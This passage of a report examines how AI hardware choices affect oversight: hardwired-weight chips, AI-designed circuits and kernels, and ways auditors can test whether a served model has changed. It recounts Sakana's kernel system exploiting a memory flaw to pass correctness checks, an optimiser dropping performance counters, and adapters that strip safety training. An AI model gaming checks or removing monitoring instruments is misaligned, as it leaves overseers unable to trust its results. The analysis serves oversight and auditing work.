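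Ljubisa Bajic, who runs Taalas, claims that HC1 produces 17,000 tokens a second for one user. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, he says this is nearly ten times faster than the best existing system, and that the chip costs a twentieth as much to build and uses a tenth of the power. A conventional chip would struggle to match that speed for a single user. Even at three bits per weight, the model fills 3 gigabytes, so reading it once for each token would take 51,000 gigabytes a second of memory traffic.

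The comparison comes mostly from Taalas, which measured its own chip and Nvidia's and took the figures for three other makers from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. AI Central noted three weeks after the launch that nobody had published independent tests, and reports from November 2026 still cite the original figure. Anyone can try the public chatbot and see that it is very fast. But comparing speed per user favours HC1, because a GPU can serve many people at once and its total output may be much closer to HC1's.

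To reach this speed, Taalas also stored the weights in a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit formats, which Bajic admits made the answers worse than on a GPU. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, written by a contractor who worked on the chip's quantisation, also describes the loss as clear. Bajic doesn't say how large it is or whether Taalas tested refusals. That is a serious gap because behaviour shifts considerably in some 4-bit builds, and the original weights can't be reloaded on this chip.

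Bajic says Taalas can turn a new model into a chip within two months. *Ankhdjet* (2026) reports that a different model changes only two of the masks for the chip's metal layers, so Taalas doesn't have to redesign the whole chip. Taalas's first plans were for a mid-sized reasoning model on HC1 technology, followed by a frontier model on a second generation of chips that uses standard 4-bit numbers. Elektroniktidningen's *Hårdkodad AI med galen prestanda* puts the mid-sized model at 20 billion parameters and says Taalas also plans to spread models over several cards.

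AMD (2026) announced in August that it had agreed to buy Taalas and would combine the company's technology with its own Instinct GPUs. Tech.eu's *AMD acquires AI chip startup Taalas for $2.9B* (2026) reports that AMD completed the purchase in November for about $2.9 billion. *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026) reports that up to $1.4 billion of that depends on conditions, and that AMD has not said which products will use the technology or when.

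Larger models are harder to build into chips. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) considers GPT-OSS 120B. If each of its 120 billion weights needs its own multiplier of 200 transistors, and a square millimetre holds 138 million transistors, the model needs about 174,000 square millimetres. A foundry can print about 858 square millimetres as one chip, so the model would take over 200 chips. Each would contain different weights and therefore need its own expensive set of masks.

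The proposed solution relies on the fact that a 4-bit weight can have only 16 values. The circuit first adds up all the inputs that share a weight, then multiplies once. With weights 0.5, 2, 0.5 and 2 and inputs 3, 1, 4 and 2, it computes

0.5 × (3 + 4) + 2 × (1 + 2) = 9.5

Each neuron, which computes one such sum, then needs 16 multipliers instead of 2,880. The wiring sets the weights by determining which inputs go to which multiplier. A chip wired like this would therefore always have the same weights, even though the paper's title includes the term "general-purpose".

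*ROMA* (2025), intended for phones and similar devices, stores a low-precision base model in ROM but, like HC1, keeps the adapters and KV cache in rewritable memory, so part of the model stays adjustable. *Ankhdjet* is an open-source compiler that turns a file of weights, each −1, 0 or 1, into a chip layout. Its first test chips, expected in 2027, are far too small for a language model, but the tool could make it easier for people outside large companies to experiment with fixed weights.

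### Would fixed weights make oversight easier?

ETN's *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea* says that correcting, fine-tuning or replacing a model built into a chip requires a new chip. If researchers discover a jailbreak, a developer using GPUs can retrain the model and load the new weights straight away. A developer whose weights are fixed in the chip would need about two months to make new chips, and would then have to install them. Until then, the developer could filter requests and answers with ordinary software, but the model would still have the weakness.

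Supporters of fixed weights can reply that fixing them also protects users. An operator can't quietly swap in a cheaper build, and a customer can't remove safety training by changing the weights. Every working chip made from the same masks contains the same weights, so the build in service is more likely to match the one that was tested. A hardware fault also can't flip a stored weight during use, although a manufacturing defect in the ROM would be permanent.

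Adapters weaken both arguments. If W is a table of fixed weights and A and B are two much smaller tables, the chip can compute

y = Wx + B(Ax)

This gives the same result as changing the weights to W + BA. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, a typical adapter needs about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Taalas supports fine-tuning on HC1, so ETN is wrong to rule it out. A developer might be able to fix a newly discovered weakness by loading an adapter.

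An attacker who can load their own adapter onto HC1 can probably weaken the model's safeguards without changing the ROM. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen and colleagues removed most refusals from Llama 2 models with adapters that cost less than $200 to train. Nobody has shown this on HC1, and whether it would work may depend on how large an adapter the chip accepts.

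| Change | GPU | Fixed weights with adapters | Fixed weights without adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole model | Load a new file | Make a new chip | Make a new chip |
| Correct a weakness by fine-tuning | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Remove safeguards by fine-tuning | Yes | Probably | No |
| Change the prompt or filters around the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A chip could accept only adapters with the developer's digital signature. That would allow repairs and keep out most attackers, but the developer could make silent changes again, so an overseer would need a record of every adapter loaded. Bajic doesn't mention a signature check on HC1.

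Even if the operator of an online service uses no adapters, customers can't see which chip produced an answer. The operator could change the instructions it adds to each prompt, or send some requests to a GPU running another model. Fixed weights are better evidence for an inspector who can examine the machine.

The choice also depends on the model's use. For a fixed task in a household appliance or factory machine, a model that nobody can alter is attractive, and ETN calls such products the best use of the technology. For a general chatbot, the inability to repair the model seems the greater danger, because people keep finding new ways to misuse these models after release. An adapter might correct some of those faults, but each new adapter would need its own safety tests.

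## AI systems that redesign the chips they run on

Engineers have long used software to turn register-transfer level (RTL) code into logic gates and lay the gates out on a chip, but people wrote the RTL. Language models now write some of it too. When OpenAI announced its chip partnership with Broadcom, its president, Greg Brockman, said the company's models had greatly reduced the area of some circuits. Exame's *IA da OpenAI encurta semanas de trabalho humano para horas* reports that he said human experts could have found the same improvements but would have needed about a month.

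If a rewritten circuit gives the same outputs as the old one for every input, a model running on it gives the same answers as before. In that respect, such a rewrite is safer than quantising a model or replacing a kernel, either of which usually changes the arithmetic slightly. The risk comes from rewrites that aren't quite equivalent, and from those that remove something nobody thought to check.

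### How the loop works

The loop starts with a target for power, performance and area (PPA). These goals conflict because adding gates can often make a multiplier faster, but the extra gates take up space and use electricity. A team might fix the clock speed and ask for the smallest circuit that can run at that speed.

The AI model then proposes a change to the RTL. Suppose a circuit computes ab + ac, which takes two multipliers and an adder. Rewriting this as a(b + c) saves a multiplier. But if b and c are whole numbers from 0 to 255, their sum can reach 510, which needs nine bits. If the new adder had only eight bits, it would compute 200 + 100 as 44.

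Simulation runs the new design on chosen inputs and compares the results with the correct ones. Random inputs would expose the faulty adder almost at once, since about half of them overflow it, but test data made up of small numbers would not. It is sometimes possible to try every input. A BF16 multiplier has about 4.3 billion pairs of inputs, which would take just over an hour to test at a million a second. Testing every pair for an FP32 multiplier would take 585 years, even at a billion a second. Simulation can also run a whole program on a whole processor, which helps find errors in how the blocks work together.

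Equivalence checking covers the inputs that simulation can't reach. The software uses a mathematical solver to search for any input for which the old and new circuits give different outputs. For the faulty adder, it might return b = 200 and c = 100. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the circuits produce the same output for every input.

However, the proof only shows that the new circuit matches the old one, including any mistakes. Solvers may also run out of time on large multipliers. Engineers can make the problem easier by excluding inputs that should never occur, but then the proof doesn't cover what happens if one does. If the numbers were floating-point, even a correct version of a(b + c) would fail the check, because rounding can make its result differ slightly from that of ab + ac. An engineer who accepted the rewrite anyway would change the chip's arithmetic and possibly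 the text that models produce.

The proof also assumes that every gate works. To guard against the silent faults described earlier, a designer might build three copies of a circuit and take a majority vote. The three copies always agree in the solver's model of the chip, so the solver would accept a rewrite that deleted two of them. Ordinary synthesis software may make the same simplification unless engineers tell it not to. The smaller circuit would pass every functional test, but it would no longer be protected against a fault in the remaining copy.

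Synthesis converts the RTL into gates and estimates the circuit's area, speed and power, which can show that a rewrite gains nothing. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to improve programs, removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a TPU. Novikov and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that Google's designers validated the change and put it into an upcoming chip, but also that the synthesis tools had independently found the same saving. The speed estimates can be wrong because the tools haven't yet laid out the wires, and synthesis doesn't test whether the RTL does what its designers intended.

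The team keeps a rewrite if it passes the checks and improves the result, and the model then tries again. Major changes to Jalapeño continued until the day OpenAI froze the RTL, according to ServeTheHome. Such late changes need the same full set of checks as early ones, but there is less time to run them.

### The results for Jalapeño and AMD

OpenAI gave some results at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 and a longer account in November. The percentages in both are the company's own. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* lists the August figures, which compare the AI-assisted circuits with human designs.

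| Part of Jalapeño | August | November |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix unit | 10% less area | About 10% less standard-cell area |
| Vector unit (called SIMD in August) | 8% less area | About 13% less standard-cell area |
| Multiplier | 56% better (BF16) | About 15% less cell area, and one clock cycle instead of two (format not stated) |
| FP4 dot-product block | 21% better | No separate figure |
| FP32 accumulator | 10% better | No separate figure |

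The matrix unit does matrix multiplication, and the vector unit applies the same operation to many numbers at once. The two accounts give matching figures for the matrix unit but different ones for the vector unit, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. The accounts may measure different things. The November figure is for standard cells, the ready-made gates that form a chip's logic, so it leaves out memory blocks. If logic filled about 60% of the vector unit, a 13% saving in logic would be a saving of about 8% in the whole unit. For this explanation to hold, the matrix unit would have to be almost entirely logic, because its two figures match. OpenAI may also have used a different baseline, or counted more of the rewrites by November.

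The multiplier figures may be compatible too. Cutting the area by 15% and halving the number of clock cycles reduces the product of the two by 57.5% (0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425), which is close to the 56% from August. However, OpenAI hasn't said how it calculated the 56% or whether both accounts describe the same multiplier.

These savings apply to parts of the chip, and OpenAI calls the November area figures estimates. It also says the changes worked in the manufactured chip, which is stronger evidence than a simulation. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, visited OpenAI's lab and confirmed that GPT-OSS, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5 scored about as well on Jalapeño as on Nvidia chips in GSM8K, a school maths test. The similar scores make a serious arithmetic fault unlikely, but they don't show whether individual answers or refusals changed.

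OpenAI reports that its best result on AMD's flagship GPU design was a 14% gain in PPA (power, performance and area) over circuits that engineers had already optimised heavily. It doesn't say which of the three the figure measures, or whether it combines them. OpenAI says the work achieved about a year's progress in less than five months. AMD has already sent a design with some of the changes for manufacture and added others to its files for future chips. OpenAI also says that AMD verified gains of less than 10% in key blocks of its next flagship CPU.

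Asianet Newsable's *Why Is AMD Stock Rising Overnight?* reports that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said she was proud of the results. Her endorsement makes it unlikely that OpenAI invented them, but it doesn't verify them, and AMD benefits from the publicity. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* notes that OpenAI didn't identify the models it used. Even if it had, outsiders couldn't repeat the work without AMD's confidential RTL.

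The AMD work matters more for oversight than Jalapeño does. OpenAI designed Jalapeño mainly for its own services, but many companies may rent AMD's chips to run their models, and they will have no obvious way to tell which circuits an AI system wrote. One of the proposals discussed in a later section is to keep records of where such circuits came from.

### The missing performance counters

Because production designs are secret, OpenAI also tested its models on two small open-source processor cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex, the second of which the OpenTitan project uses in a security chip. In one task, a model received a core's RTL and had to increase the core's throughput, the number of instructions completed per second. In the other, it received written requirements and templates showing how the core connects to the rest of the system, and had to design the core.

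Throughput is instructions per clock cycle multiplied by cycles per second. A core that completes 0.5 instructions per cycle at 200 million cycles per second executes 100 million instructions per second. One that completes 0.8 instructions per cycle at 150 million cycles per second executes 120 million, so it scores higher despite its slower clock. OpenAI checked the outputs in simulation and measured instructions per cycle on programs the models hadn't seen. It estimated clock speed with Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool. A design scored zero if it failed a check or took up more than 16 times the original core's area.

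The evaluation included 9,881 scored runs. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on both cores, with about 112,000 tokens per run. All five models scored better on new designs than on improved versions of the existing cores.

OpenAI attributes part of this gap to the written requirements, rather than to the models being better at designing cores than at editing them. The requirements let the models omit features of the original cores, including some instructions and the performance counters. Performance counters record how often particular events happen inside a chip, such as completing an instruction or waiting for memory. Engineers use them to find out why a program is slow. Security software can monitor them for unusual activity, and an inspector might use them to check roughly what work a chip has been doing.

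Adding a counter didn't improve a core's score in this test, because it didn't help the core run the test programs. It might also have lengthened a signal's path and slowed the clock, and it took tokens to design. Saving area can't have been much of a reason to leave counters out, because a core could grow to 16 times its original size. OpenAI doesn't report how many designs lacked counters or how much of the higher score their absence explains.

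When a model edits existing RTL, the old circuit acts as a specification, even for features nobody wrote down. An equivalence check that included the counters' outputs would reject a version without them. When a model works from written requirements, there is no old circuit to compare against, so only the listed features are protected. An optimiser that isn't hostile to oversight can still remove an instrument that oversight depends on if its score doesn't depend on the instrument.

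OpenAI suggests requiring the missing features, "setting a tighter limit on circuit area, and checking timing after physical synthesis". Requiring the features would protect the counters. A tighter area limit might make the problem worse for any useful feature that still isn't required, because omitting it would free up scarce space. Parity checks, debugging connections and the circuits behind attestation are all at risk, since they take up area and contribute nothing to speed.

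Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, makes a similar point in an interview for Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*. If a team asks a model for the "best" chip without formally defining the word, he said, "You will play whack-a-mole." The team can reduce the problem by first writing a list of everything the old chip did, then requiring a reason for each removal.

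### AlphaChip, ArchAgent and Redwood

Google's AlphaChip works at a later stage of design. It decides where to place large blocks, such as memories, on a chip's surface, without changing the logic. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, trained it by reinforcement learning. The system placed blocks one at a time and then received a score based on estimated wire length and how crowded the layout was. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts. Google DeepMind said in 2024 that it had used AlphaChip for three generations of TPUs.

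Other researchers questioned whether AlphaChip beat existing software. For *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues built their own version from the published information and found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a much older search method, generally did better. Markov, who worked for the design-software company Synopsys, published another critique. Google's researchers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the 2023 study had not first trained the system on other chips, which was central to the method, and had used far less computing power. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues did not have Google's confidential TPU designs, so they could not have repeated that training exactly.

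The TPUs show that AlphaChip's layouts were good enough to manufacture, but not that another method would have done worse, which is what the dispute was about. The AMD results have the same problem, because only the company that owns the baseline can check the comparison.

ArchAgent, built on AlphaEvolve by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, changes a processor's logic. It designed a cache replacement policy, the rule for which data to discard when a chip's fast memory is full. In two days it found a policy that beat the previous best by 5.3% in instructions per cycle on traces of Google's workloads. On an older and more heavily studied set of tests, it took 18 days to beat the previous best by 0.9%. A correctly built replacement policy affects how quickly a program runs, not what it computes, so choosing a poor one is less serious than making a mistake in a multiplier.

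An AI system did much more of the work on Redwood, an accelerator from Architect Labs. Two human architects wrote the specification. The company says its system then produced the RTL, tested it, and wrote the firmware and kernels in less than two weeks. The Russian site iXBT reports in *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* that a new version was running less than 48 hours after a change to the specification.

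So far Redwood has run only on an FPGA, the type of rewirable chip used in Thompson's experiment. On the FPGA, the small version of the design produced 12.1 tokens a second with a 600-million-parameter model, while Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano produced 28. Architect Labs predicts that an ordinary chip made from the design would produce 49 tokens a second and use about half the Jetson's power. The claimed 3.4-fold advantage comes from dividing power by speed, which gives 0.027 joules per token for the predicted chip and 0.093 for the Jetson. The predicted speed is about four times the measured one, and would need a clock of roughly 1,000 megahertz instead of 250 if speed rises in proportion to the clock.

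Architect Labs reports 95% test coverage and says the first version sent to the FPGA had no errors. Code coverage is the share of the RTL that ran in at least one test, and functional coverage is the share of the planned situations that the tests reached. High coverage of either kind doesn't guarantee that the circuit gives the right result for every number. The same system wrote both the design and the tests, so it could have misread the specification the same way in both. The usual protection is to have someone else write the tests. If an AI system also writes the firmware, an independent team should check that too.

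### Kernels written by AI

AI systems can change kernels much faster than circuits, because a new kernel does not have to be manufactured. OpenAI says that AI-written versions of selected parts of GPT-OSS ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster on Jalapeño than versions by human experts. The gain for the whole model is smaller. For example, if one part takes 40% of the running time and becomes 1.5 times faster, the total running time falls by about 13%, which makes the model about 15% faster.

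SemiAnalysis reports that some of the kernels are about 3,000 lines long, and that OpenAI tests them with correctness checks and its own sanitiser, a program that looks for errors such as reading the wrong part of memory. People were closely involved in the early kernels. Later, Codex produced working, efficient kernels for DeepSeek without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers.

Testing a kernel is harder in one way than testing a rewritten circuit, because a new kernel usually adds numbers in a different order and the test has to allow a small difference from the reference. An optimiser can take advantage of that tolerance, for example by doing part of the work at lower precision. The kernel would pass the test but could still change some of the model's answers when the top tokens have nearly equal scores, as described earlier.

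A flaw in the evaluation code can make reported speed-ups unreliable. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write kernels for Nvidia GPUs, and claimed that many ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones. Outside programmers tested them and found that one with a claimed 150-fold speed-up was actually about three times slower. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

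Such a flaw can arise when a test computes the right answer first, then gives the kernel the same memory for its output. A kernel that does nothing leaves the right answer in place, so it appears correct and extremely fast. An optimiser can select such a kernel without being told to cheat, because it keeps whatever scores best.

The problem in Sakana's case could also occur in circuit design. OpenAI and Synopsys are training GPT-Synopsys, a model that will use Synopsys's design and verification tools. OpenAI describes these tools as trusted evaluators, and they are far more mature than Sakana's test code. But a model trained against one set of checks might learn to exploit their weaknesses, and its mistakes would then pass the same checks. Verifying the finished design with another company's tools would give some protection.

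### Does the process feed itself?

In its June 2026 announcement of Jalapeño, OpenAI described a "flywheel" in which better infrastructure leads to better models, which bring in more revenue to spend on infrastructure. It also said that models already in use were helping to improve the hardware for future ones. The worry is that each round could speed up the next until people can no longer check the changes.

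Whether the gains from AI-designed chips keep growing depends on how much each round of improvement adds compared with the one before. Suppose the first round raises efficiency by 10%, and every later round adds half as much as the previous one. The total approaches 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20%, and progress levels off. If every round added more than the last, the gains would keep growing. Nobody has published a measurement of the ratio between successive gains for chip design.

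Researchers have measured one small part of the loop. AlphaEvolve, which relies on Google's Gemini models, made a kernel used to train those models 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training time by 1%.

Manufacturing also slows the loop. Jalapeño's nine-month design phase ended in November 2025, OpenAI planned to start using the chip by the end of 2026, and SemiAnalysis expects most of the production in late 2027. A circuit improvement therefore takes well over a year to reach users. Kernel improvements can be much faster. OpenAI used them to more than double Jalapeño's throughput in some settings in under two weeks. An overseer worried about speed should look at kernels first, although a bad kernel is much easier to replace than a bad circuit.

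People still make the main decisions in all these projects. OpenAI has never claimed that AI invented Jalapeño's architecture, and Redwood began with a human specification. Sagar Karandikar, one of ArchAgent's developers, told Tom's Hardware that "there is still a lot of human guidance", with people supplying the broad ideas and the model working out the details.

This is good evidence against a loop that runs without people today, but the division of work is shifting. In OpenAI's test with written requirements, the models made architectural decisions about how data would move through the core and how to split the work into stages. Human control over goals also doesn't prevent omissions like the one in that test, where people set a goal that left out the counters.

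### OpenAI's rules on self-improvement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the dangerous capabilities the company tracks and what it must do when a model reaches them. One of the three categories is AI self-improvement, which the framework defines as the ability to accelerate AI research, including by increasing the system's own capability.

A model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineering assistant would have in 2024. OpenAI must then apply stronger security controls. A model reaches the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist. The other would be an improvement as large as that from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace continuing for several months.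 At the Critical level, OpenAI must stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Neither threshold mentions chip design. It could count indirectly under the second Critical test if better chips helped OpenAI produce new generations of models five times as fast, but a 13% saving in one unit of an inference chip is far too small for that. Whether it counts under the High test depends on whether "researcher" includes hardware engineers and whether work on the chips that run a model is AI research. A strict reading would exclude chip design, but a broader one is at least as reasonable, because the definition refers to accelerating research and OpenAI itself presents cheaper computing as a way to get better models.

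*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises the Critical threshold on other grounds. Seven months at five times the normal speed would produce almost three years' worth of progress before the rule took effect. The framework also doesn't define a generational improvement precisely enough to measure one. In the published safety report for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluators. This last objection applies strongly to chip design, where the RTL and the baselines are also secret.

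Rules made for another risk may cover some chip design by AI systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that, after rating GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the company began monitoring all internal use of Astra models with access to tools. That includes Astra models operating chip-design software. But the monitors look for misaligned behaviour, so they probably wouldn't flag a model that leaves out a counter because nobody asked for one.

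Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI is now rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that much of the text dates from 2023, before the company had a chip of its own. The new version could settle whether circuits and kernels count as self-improvement by naming them in the definition. It could also specify who outside OpenAI will check the measurements.

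## Detecting a change by testing the model

Customers and outside auditors usually can't inspect the kernels, firmware or circuits that run a model. They can send it prompts and study the answers, and a cooperative provider may also share some of the values the model computed to produce them. Such tests can show that a model's behaviour or arithmetic has changed, but they rarely show which hardware or software layer caused the change.

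### How many prompts a safety test needs

Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests on its old hardware, and an auditor wants to know whether the rate has risen to 3% on the new hardware. The auditor first chooses a significance level, which is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the test's power, which is the chance of detecting a real change. Common choices are 5% and 80%. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and each build gets its own independent sample of prompts, the number needed for each build is about

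n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 follows from the 5% and the 80%. For rates of 2% and 3%,

n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.01² ≈ 3,800

Smaller changes are much harder to detect, because the number of prompts needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference. Detecting a rise from 2% to 2.5% would take about 13,800 prompts per build.

For rarer failures, an auditor may see none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a run with no failures shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the auditor needs about 47,000 trials to show the same thing.

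These figures assume that every answer gets the right label. A judge that labels 1% of safe answers harmful would report about 300 failures in 30,000 trials, and somebody would have to check them all. If the judge misses half of the harmful answers, 30,000 trials with no reported failures show only that the rate of harmful answers is below 2 in 10,000.

They also assume that the trials are independent, but responses to a collection of harmful prompts often aren't. In the refusal study by Larsen, Llama 3.1 8B complied in 5.9% of its responses to 876 prompts. It complied 45.9% of the time with the 112 prompts about copyright, which suggests that these prompts account for nearly all of the compliance. An auditor who used the overall rate would mostly be measuring how the model responds to prompts about copyright.

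Similar prompts tend to succeed or fail together, so each one adds less information. If prompts come in groups of m and the results within a group have a correlation of r, the sample must be 1 + (m − 1)r times as large. With ten versions of each request and a correlation of 0.3, the test needs about 14,000 prompts instead of 3,800.

### Using the same prompts on both builds

Auditors can often manage with fewer prompts by giving both builds the same ones. Most harmful requests get a refusal from both, and a few get compliance from both. Only the prompts that get different labels tell the auditor anything about the change. In terms of the shift and churn defined earlier, the number of prompts needed is roughly

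n = 7.85 × churn / shift²

If the two builds' answers to a prompt were unrelated, rates of 2% and 3% would give churn of about 4.9%, and the test would still need 3,800 prompts. If instead 1.25% of prompts went from refusal to compliance and 0.25% went the other way, the shift would still be one point, but churn would be only 1.5% and about 1,200 prompts would be enough.

The same formula helps interpret studies that found no shift. Kaya tested an 8-bit build of Llama on 562 forced-start prompts, with churn of 10.1%. A test of that size reliably detects only shifts of about four points or more, so it could have missed a two-point shift.

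Some churn occurs even when the hardware has not changed. Larsen found that 5% to 12% of prompts, depending on the model, got different labels across five runs with greedy decoding, and 12% to 24% did at a temperature of 1.0. The judge caused some of the changes under greedy decoding, including at least nine of the 81 for one model. An auditor should therefore first compare repeated runs of the old build, using the same judge, to see how much churn to expect.

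Repeating each prompt helps show which individual requests now get a different answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time with greedy decoding, but only 90.3% at a temperature of 1.0. For estimating the overall shift with a fixed number of queries, though, adding new prompts is usually better than repeating old ones.

### Is an API serving the model it claims?

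A refusal test can miss a change that affects other behaviour. An auditor can instead test whether text from an API differs statistically from text from a trusted copy of the model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a test that needs only the text.

The auditor collects several answers to each prompt from both sources and measures how similar any two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. The test then computes

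D = (average similarity within the trusted answers) + (average similarity within the API's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

For example, two trusted answers might match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two API answers at 14, and one of each at 10. D would then be 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. If both sources were serving the same build, the three averages would be about equal and D would be close to zero. To check whether 6 could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recomputes D each time. The test raises an alarm if fewer than 5% of the shuffled values are at least as large as the original.

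With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of five models. It did much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It could also detect further training after only 42 steps. Even training on computer code changed how the model continued Wikipedia articles.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in summer 2024, using a stricter 1% significance level. Eleven differed from Meta's published weights, whether the reference ran at 16 or 32 bits. Each test cost less than a dollar. Some endpoints differed from Meta's weights by about as much as a different company's model did. Together AI was one of two providers that disclosed changes likely to affect the text. It said it used quantisation, but its endpoints passed every test. It may not have quantised those endpoints,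 or the tests may have missed the change. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, had much less success with 8-bit builds. They trained text classifiers to tell 8-bit builds from the originals, but accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than chance. The same kind of classifier was about 98% accurate at telling different models apart. The equality test's power on smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, the rate expected from false alarms alone.

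The two studies used similar prompts and answer lengths, so it isn't clear why their results differ so much. The 77.4% median includes easier targets such as watermarks, but Gao and colleagues also reported good power against 8-bit weights. Until someone resolves this, passing the test is weak evidence that the weights are at full precision. Missing an 8-bit build may matter less than missing a 4-bit one, since Kaya's 8-bit builds behaved much like the originals.

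Simpler checks don't solve the problem. Quantisation may barely change a benchmark score. An FP8 build of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 78.2% for the original. Comparing greedy answers word for word is too strict. When Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several API services, none of the answers exactly matched those from their own machines. They also warn that different inference engines can make the equality test flag a provider that is serving the right model. An auditor looking for changes in the lower layers may still want to know about a new engine, but a flag from the test doesn't prove that the provider has switched to a cheaper model.

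The choice of prompt affects the result as well. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested whether an auditor could spot a 4-bit version of a 600-million-parameter model in place of the 16-bit original. On a prompt with many plausible answers, 42% of the 4-bit version's answers gave it away. On a more predictable prompt, only 6% did, barely above the false-alarm rate of about 5%. If a share ε of requests goes to the 4-bit version and a share q of its answers give it away, the number of queries needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer is

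m = 3/(εq)

For ε = 0.1 and q = 0.42, this is about 72 answers. In practice the auditor would probably need several times as many, because 72 answers from the honest model would also produce three or four false alarms.

Auditors of closed models have no published weights to compare with, but they can compare a model's output with text from a source they trust. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared unofficial resellers with the developers' own APIs and found, for instance, that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave statistically different answers on maths and science questions. According to the study, passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts used. An auditor could compare an API's answers before and after a suspected hardware change. A difference would show that something had changed, but the developer might have updated the weights at the same time.

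Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. These reveal far more than the text does, and Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest evidence from software alone. But the auditor needs the model's weights to know what the values should be, and the provider has to release the log probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI's API returned them for the 20 most likely tokens at each step, while Anthropic's returned none. They also varied between Nvidia's A100 and H100 GPUs and between inference engines, so the auditor has to decide how large a difference to accept.

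### Recomputing logged answers

An auditor who has the weights can check a provider's work by rerunning some of the prompts and answers in the provider's log on trusted hardware. The auditor already has the whole answer, so the model can process it all at once, like a prompt, which is much faster than generating it. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained with the help of untrusted volunteers' computers, reports a speed-up of up to 100 times.

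The auditor can check a random sample of answer batches instead of all of them. If a change affects every batch and a check always detects it, checking a random 1% of batches gives a 95% chance of finding the change within about 300 batches. A mathematical proof that the provider ran the right computation would be stronger evidence, but *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) estimates that existing methods would take about 23 days to produce one for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

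TOPLOC compares activations. As the model runs, the provider's software records the 128 largest activations in the last layer once every 32 tokens, and stores them in 258 bytes. It uses the largest ones because rounding affects them least. The auditor recomputes the activations and counts how many have a different exponent from the one recorded. The exponent is the part of a number that sets its scale. For activations with the same exponent, the auditor measures how far apart the remaining digits are. BF16 has 128 evenly spaced values for each exponent, so this distance is counted in steps.

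| Measure | Limit | Worst honest run | Closest run with a different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations with a different exponent (out of 128) | 38 | 28 | 125 |
| Average distance for the rest (steps) | 10 | 6.3 | Not reported |
| Median distance for the rest (steps) | 8 | 4 | Not reported |

The runs with the expected model and prompt used A100 and RTX 4090 GPUs, one or two at a time, and three different attention kernels. TOPLOC accepted all of them and rejected every run with a different model or an altered prompt. Even a short added instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67 exponents. However, Ong and colleagues chose the limits after looking at the errors in these runs, so these results are weak evidence of how often TOPLOC would wrongly reject runs on a chip that was not tested.

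The limits also leave room for small changes. If a new build moved each recorded activation by five steps, or roughly 2% to 4% of its value, the average and median would both stay within their limits. A few activations would cross into another exponent, but far fewer than 38. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that FP8 and BF16 are so close that TOPLOC may only distinguish them reliably when both sides use the same GPU set-up and attention kernel. They didn't test KV cache compression, and they expect slight retraining to be hard to detect.

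### Setting a tolerance for honest differences

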